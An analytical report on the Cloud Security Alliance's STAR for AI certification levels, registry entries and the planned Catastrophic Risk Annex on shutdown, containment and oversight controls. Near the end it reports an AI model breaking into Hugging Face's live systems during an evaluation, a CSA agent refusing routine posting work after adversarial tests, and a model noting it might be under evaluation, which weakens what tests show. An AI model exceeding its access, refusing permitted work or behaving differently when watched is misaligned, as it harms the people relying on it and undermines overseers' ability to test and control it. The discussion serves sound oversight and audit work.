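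On 5 March 2026 CSA published two documents for auditors. *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) sets conditions for certification bodies that assess companies against the AICM as part of an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 audit. These conditions add to ISO's own rules, including ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published the previous July for bodies that certify AI management systems. BSI, the British standards body, presented ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) contains a maturity model that auditors use to score how well a company manages each area of controls.

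A company can now reach Level 2 in four ways:

- **ISO/IEC 27001.** The company extends its information security certificate to AI by adding the AICM's controls. It doesn't need ISO/IEC 42001.
- **ISO/IEC 42001.** The auditor assesses the AICM's more specific controls as well as the company's management system.
- **Both ISO standards.** CSA calls this the broadest package and aims it at highly regulated industries.
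- **SOC 2.** This is a report in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, related matters such as privacy. For STAR for AI, the accountants add AI-specific criteria, according to Coalfire's *Preparing for STAR Attestation in AI*.

Every route also requires an AI-CAIQ that has passed Valid-AI-ted, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. The rules seem to have confused even auditors. In *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, Colby (2026) wrote for the audit firm Linford & Co. in August that Level 2 was possible only with ISO/IEC 42001. Colby may have relied on CSA's earlier scheme page, which has that rule.

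Companies with the original badge have kept it. In November 2026 CSA still showed Microsoft and Zendesk at Level 2, with the label "ValidAIted AI CAIQ + ISO/IEC 42001". Maven AGI, which makes customer service AI agents, joined the registry only in May 2026, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Maven AGI Inc* (2026) shows the same label. Either CSA kept awarding Level 2 on the original terms after March, or it uses one label for both versions. The label doesn't show whether an auditor tested the AICM's controls, so a buyer has to ask the company.

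### Who has taken part

CSA's announcements don't include a total for STAR for AI entries by level. Its figures for the whole registry conflict. Reavis wrote of more than 4,000 assessments in June 2025, but CSA's figure in 2026 was just over 3,400. At least four companies have reached Level 2. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first, in November 2025. Andesite AI became the third on 28 January 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification*, and Maven AGI had reached Level 2 by August.

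Some less prominent companies have taken part at Level 1. Breakout Learning, an education company, announced that it had published a self-assessment, and an Australian software provider appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Critical AI* from February 2026.

Anthropic and Sierra, which sells conversational AI to businesses, have participated less than the publicity suggests. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) called them "early leaders" at the October 2025 launch because they had posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic (2025) had announced its certificate that January, before STAR for AI existed. The certificate was still the only item in the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) on 1 December 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Conversational AI* (2025) also showed a cloud questionnaire for Sierra in March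 2026, but no AI-CAIQ. Neither company had a STAR for AI level at those times.

The other three founding partners of the AI Safety Initiative had no STAR for AI entries under their own names when last checked:

- OpenAI had only a cloud questionnaire from June 2025, which CSA had marked as out of date by August 2026 in the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024). StackPosture, a site that collects vendors' security credentials, lists an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for OpenAI, so a company can hold a certificate without posting it.
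- Google had only cloud entries in August 2026 in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Google*. It had put its cloud questionnaire through Valid-AI-ted two months earlier, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Google Cloud Platform* (2017).
- Amazon had only cloud entries in October 2026 in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Amazon*.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for GCP* (2026) could mislead buyers. It uses Google Cloud Platform's name and includes an AI-CAIQ from August 2026, but it isn't among Google's own listings, and it is unclear who filed it.

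### What a buyer learns from Microsoft's entry

The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Microsoft 365* covers Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, in the same entry as email, Teams and other products. The entry has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a cloud questionnaire that Microsoft renewed in October 2026, and an AI questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) from 18 November 2025. A prospective customer, such as a hospital, can use the questionnaires to see which controls Microsoft says it has and how it divides responsibility with customers.

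By 21 November 2026, however, CSA had marked Microsoft's AI-CAIQ as "Deprecated" because Microsoft hadn't renewed it in time. CSA notes that this doesn't necessarily mean non-compliance and advises buyers to ask for an update. CSA still displayed the Level 2 badge, which Microsoft had earned partly with that questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Zendesk* (2014) gives Zendesk's AI-CAIQ the same date as Microsoft's, so it would have lapsed at the same time unless Zendesk renewed it.

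The hospital can't see Microsoft's Valid-AI-ted score. It also can't learn how often Copilot gives wrong answers or obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a document. An audit in March 2026 found no failures to meet ISO/IEC 42001, according to Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit*, but the certificate doesn't cover a customer's own content, permissions or agents. If the hospital has set its file permissions badly, Copilot could show a receptionist a confidential patient record while working as Microsoft designed it.

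It is also easy to misread which products an entry covers. In August 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Microsoft* listed no AI entry for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, so the badge for Microsoft 365 doesn't cover Azure. Zendesk's registry entry is under the company's name, but its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only some of its products, according to StackPosture.

### Certificates for AI agents

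In July 2026, CSA began letting companies display AIUC-1 certificates for AI agents in their registry entries. *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that certification requires quarterly red-teaming, in which testers attack an agent to find its weaknesses, and a yearly review of legal, operational and technical controls. CSA contributed to the standard but doesn't issue the certificate.

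This addition matters because red-teaming tests what an agent does. It also shows that the STAR for AI levels rank products poorly by how much testing they have had. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Intercom, Inc* (2016) includes an AIUC-1 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a recent AI-CAIQ for Intercom, a customer service software company. Intercom is still at Level 1, below Microsoft, even though CSA doesn't list quarterly red-teaming among the requirements for Level 2. As with Microsoft, buyers don't get the results that matter most. Intercom's entry gives the date of the AIUC-1 certificate, but not which attacks the testers tried or how many succeeded.

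### How much the badges prove

The best argument for STAR for AI is that it saves work. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* describes the alternative, in which every customer questions every supplier separately. Under the scheme, each supplier can answer the same 320 questions once, and buyers can compare their answers. This saves work only if buyers accept the public answers instead of sending their own questionnaires, and CSA has not published figures on how many do so for AI.

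Companies assess themselves at Level 1, which is open to criticism, but their public answers still have some value. A supplier takes a bigger risk by making a false statement to every customer at once than by exaggerating in a sales meeting, and a customer can write the answer into a contract. The auditors' larger role since March 2026 addresses the criticism better, provided buyers can find out which companies have been through the newer assessment.

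Another concern is that the assessed company pays the auditor. Financial audits work the same way, and if each buyer paid for its own audit, the duplication would return. Outside rules for certification bodies also limit the conflict of interest. Valid-AI-ted is harder to defend because CSA writes the controls, runs the grader, charges non-members for it and awards the badge, and CSA's announcements don't mention any outside supervision.

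Security Boulevard also complains that companies selling security for AI agents are missing from the registry, although their products address the risks that CSA wants others to control. At least one company in a related business has since joined. Trustethica, which sells software for monitoring AI activity, passed Valid-AI-ted in August 2026, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Trustethica* (2026).

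The most serious gap in the evidence is that there seems to be no study of whether companies with a STAR for AI badge have fewer security incidents. With so few companies at Level 2, it would be hard to do one yet. Auditors are careful not to promise fewer incidents. In *Certificate*, issued to Amazon under the older cloud scheme, the auditor EY CertifyPoint warns that it doesn't vouch for how well the company performs, because the assessment relied on samples.

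Awards and press releases show that companies find the badges useful for marketing, but they don't fill the gap. The AICM won a 2026 CSO Award, and Valid-AI-ted won silver in a contest for compliance products. Zendesk advertised that it had earned both levels "ahead of everyone else in our industry", and Cobalt, a security testing company, presented its pledge as an achievement in CIO Influence's *Cobalt Achieves CSA AI Trustworthy Pledge*. Buyers saying that a listing had changed what they bought would be better evidence, but the three case studies on CSA's programme page are about the older STAR programme. Renewals are another good measure, since a company that benefited from its first questionnaire has a reason to fill in the next one, but Microsoft was late with its first renewal.

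## The Catastrophic Risk Annex

The planned Catastrophic Risk Annex would extend the AICM to large-scale, irreversible and society-wide AI failures. CSA announced it in April 2026 and aims to finish it in December 2027. It focuses mainly on people losing the ability to oversee AI systems, and on systems behaving in ways that nobody controls. CSA wants to write controls for these cases that an outside auditor can test. As of early December 2026, CSA doesn't seem to have published any of these controls.

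### Why CSA wants new controls

In *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) argues that traditional risk frameworks don't account for systems that act by themselves, use tools and run across critical infrastructure. It calls many existing controls too abstract to validate, too static to capture how a system behaves while running, and too narrow to address systemic failures. CSA doesn't say which controls it means, but some in its own AI Controls Matrix fit the description.

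AIS-11 is too abstract for an auditor to fail anyone against it, because it doesn't define "security boundaries for agents". The yearly checksum in MDS-08 only shows whether the model file has changed, but an agent running on an unchanged file can still do something new and harmful when it gets new instructions or tools. The whole approach is also too narrow, because an audit looks at one organisation at a time. If thousands of companies run agents on the same model, one fault could affect them all at once, even if each had passed its audit.

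CSA describes the Annex's subject as the "highest-impact, lowest-probability risks" of advanced AI, but many experts would dispute "lowest-probability". In MIT's survey *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends. These are opinions, and the survey covered familiar harms such as fraud as well as AI systems pursuing unintended goals, but a 10% chance in five years is far too high to call low-probability.

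### How CSA plans to write them

CSA will first identify the AICM controls that matter most for catastrophic risk, then write new ones where it finds gaps. The new controls will include limits on autonomy, rules for the tools an agent can use, and containment. For each control, CSA will define what evidence a company must show and how an assessor should test it. The evidence could include logs from running systems, red-team results, and records of incident drills.

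*Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (Reavis, 2026) adds that experts will do some scoring by the Delphi method, in which they score separately, see how the rest of the group scored, and revise their answers over several rounds. MIT used the same method. It is a good way to find out which dangers experts think CSA should tackle first, but it can't show that a control works, since a whole panel can agree and be wrong. The pilot audits, which Reavis says will examine model providers' safety practices, matter more for showing whether controls work.

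Coefficient Giving funds the project as its "founding benefactor". CSA hasn't given the size of the grant in its announcements or on the project page, so it is hard to tell how many experts and audits it could support. Catteddu leads the work with John Yeoh, CSA's chief scientific officer.

A group of experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security is supposed to write the controls and look for weaknesses in them. The inclusion of national security experts suggests that deliberate misuse of AI might also be in scope, though CSA's descriptions focus on loss of control. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* page, the group is open to qualified experts and to members of the CSAI Foundation's Executive Advisory Committee. That committee includes people from leading AI companies and cloud providers, so some members could write controls that auditors later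 apply to their employers. This is common in standards work and hard to avoid, because these employees know the systems best. CSA could ease the concern by publishing the members' names and affiliations, but the project page names only the two leads.

### A schedule that has loosened

The April plan has four dated phases. By the end of July, the project page had a looser timeline:

| Period | April plan | Project page |
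|---|---|---|
| June–September 2026 | Controls in wording that auditors can use, a catalogue of high-risk scenarios, and evidence requirements | Kickoff in June, when the expert group meets and defines the scope and types of control |
| October–December 2026 | Test protocols | Drafting of the controls, continuing into 2027 |
| January–June 2027 | Pilot audits, training for assessors, and examples for others to reuse | Pilot audits at some point in 2027 |
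| July–December 2027 | Registry entries, comparisons between organisations, and a report on the state of catastrophic risk controls | The finished Annex, in December |

In April, CSA expected to finish wording the controls by the end of September 2026, but the schedule on the project page extends drafting into the year of the pilots. The completion date hasn't changed, which leaves less time to fix any problems found in the pilots. The page also doesn't mention the registry entries or the final report. CSA may still intend to produce them, but without registry entries, buyers would have no public way to see who had passed.

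On 5 August the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the project's launch for a second time, now listing three phases but no dates. It said the expert group "will convene", although days earlier the project page had described the group as "convened and at work".

There is little sign of output since then. Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026) noted in April that CSA had not provided text for specific controls. In late November, CSA's Foundation page still listed the project as "Advancing", and none of the three newest AI publications there was part of it. The expert group may well have a private draft, but under the April plan the first phase should have ended two months earlier, and no controls, scenarios or test protocols appear to be public. CSA is inviting organisations to express interest in a pilot audit but hasn't named any that have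 agreed to one.

### What a shutdown test could show

CSA wants to test, for example, whether anyone can bypass human approval of an AI's actions, whether limits on those actions prevent "unsafe escalation", whether kill switches and rollback work under pressure, and whether monitoring detects unexpected behaviour. As TechInformed notes, NIST already calls for procedures to disengage or deactivate systems that depart from their intended use. The Annex would add a shared way to check that those procedures work.

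Suppose a company uses an AI agent to manage its cloud servers. The kill switch stops the agent, and rollback returns the servers to an earlier state. CSA hasn't defined "under pressure", but a sensible test might take place during heavy traffic, with part of the network down and the usual operator away. The auditor and the company would agree beforehand on what counts as a pass, for example that the agent stops within one minute. The auditor could then observe:

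- how long the agent kept acting after someone pressed the switch
- whether its passwords and access keys stopped working
- whether the tasks it had queued or handed to other agents stopped too
- whether the restored servers matched a copy saved before the test
- whether the staff on duty knew who had the authority to press the switch.

This would be more useful evidence than a written statement that a kill switch exists. A company would probably learn something from its first such drill.

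A few successful drills are only weak evidence that a shutdown switch is reliable. If the switch works in 20 out of 20 drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because a switch that fails that often has about a 5% chance of passing all 20. It would take roughly 3,000 drills without a failure to show with the same confidence that the switch fails less than once in a thousand attempts, assuming that real emergencies resemble the drills.

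A more basic limit is that rollback can restore a deleted file but can't unsend an email or recover a payment that has already left the bank. Because the Annex is about irreversible harm, shutting the system down quickly matters more than having a good backup.

The switch also works only on agents that the company knows about. In an April 2026 survey from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Press Releases*, 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems. In another survey, 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, which would make it hard to know when to press the switch or for an auditor to rely on the logs.

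A successful drill is also limited evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Another company may run the same model with more access and no working switch. The model may behave differently when nobody is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use, although it doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour because it considered this possibility.

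The problem affects tests of a kill switch less than most other tests, because a switch that cuts off an agent's computing power and access keys shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. It has more effect on tests of the model's own conduct, including the planned ones for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Reavis also reports a "significant" gap between how agents behave in controlled tests and in sustained use. CSA's answer is to test in real working environments, which should help, although an auditor can't safely stage a catastrophe in one.

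### Can anyone audit catastrophic risk?

An auditor can test a company's claim that it can stop every copy of an agent within a minute, but not its promise to develop AI responsibly. The Annex would be worth doing even if it only turned such promises into claims that can be tested. Companies could also reuse the audit evidence, as with the rest of STAR.

Outside checking of catastrophic risk has already begun, mostly through METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. So large AI companies will sometimes give outsiders access, which is encouraging for CSA's own pilots. In March, METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed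 Anthropic's argument about the risk of models automating AI research.

METR's next review, in October 2026, is the best evidence on both sides of the question. Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing unintended aims) was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR discussed examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view, which is a strong reason to have outside reviewers.

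But METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It wasn't confident its own methods would detect a higher risk. If specialists with access to unpublished material can't settle the question, a certification auditor with a list of controls is unlikely to. CSA's word "proof" is therefore much too strong for misalignment, though an auditor could establish narrower facts, such as whether a shutdown worked when tested.

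METR's reasoning also suggests that if a system is safe mainly because its model is weak, an Annex result could be out of date as soon as the company installs a better model. STAR certificates built on ISO standards can last three years, which would be far too long for such a system. CSA hasn't said whether a new model would require a new test.

CSA's focus on what auditors "can actually test" keeps the project practical, but it could also mean that the hardest risks get too little attention. Timing a shutdown is easier than finding out whether a model would behave well with far more power than it has now, so the Annex could end up with many controls on shutdown and few on how models would use greater power. Even the testable controls need careful wording. CSA wants to verify that human approval "cannot be bypassed", but a failed attempt to bypass it shows only that those testers didn't find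 a way in the time they had.

CSA also has no past AI catastrophes to test these controls against, the way a bank can test its fraud controls against its fraud losses. It could use smaller incidents instead, such as agents exceeding their permissions, which more than half of organisations in another CSA survey reported. It would then have to assume that controls which prevent small failures also prevent very large ones.

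The tests can do harm. In July 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) issued emergency guidance after an AI model broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Reavis describes a milder case, in which one of CSA's own agents refused to post to a community platform after repeated adversarial tests, though it had done so routinely for weeks. This is a single anecdote, but an auditor should check both that a system stops when told to and that it still does its job after the test.

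### Whether December 2027 is soon enough

Forecasters disagree about how capable AI will be when the Annex is due. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If these forecasts are right, CSA could publish the finished Annex after the systems it most needs to cover are already in use, and the pilots will have tested weaker systems.

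The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Dwarkesh Patel published that month, Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. That would give CSA more than a decade to revise the Annex and train auditors. But he also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert.

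CSA could bring some of the work forward without knowing who is right. Controls on shutdown, access and containment depend less on unsolved research than controls on a model's aims do, so CSA could publish drafts of those three while the rest of the Annex is still in progress. Companies could start running the drills in early 2027.
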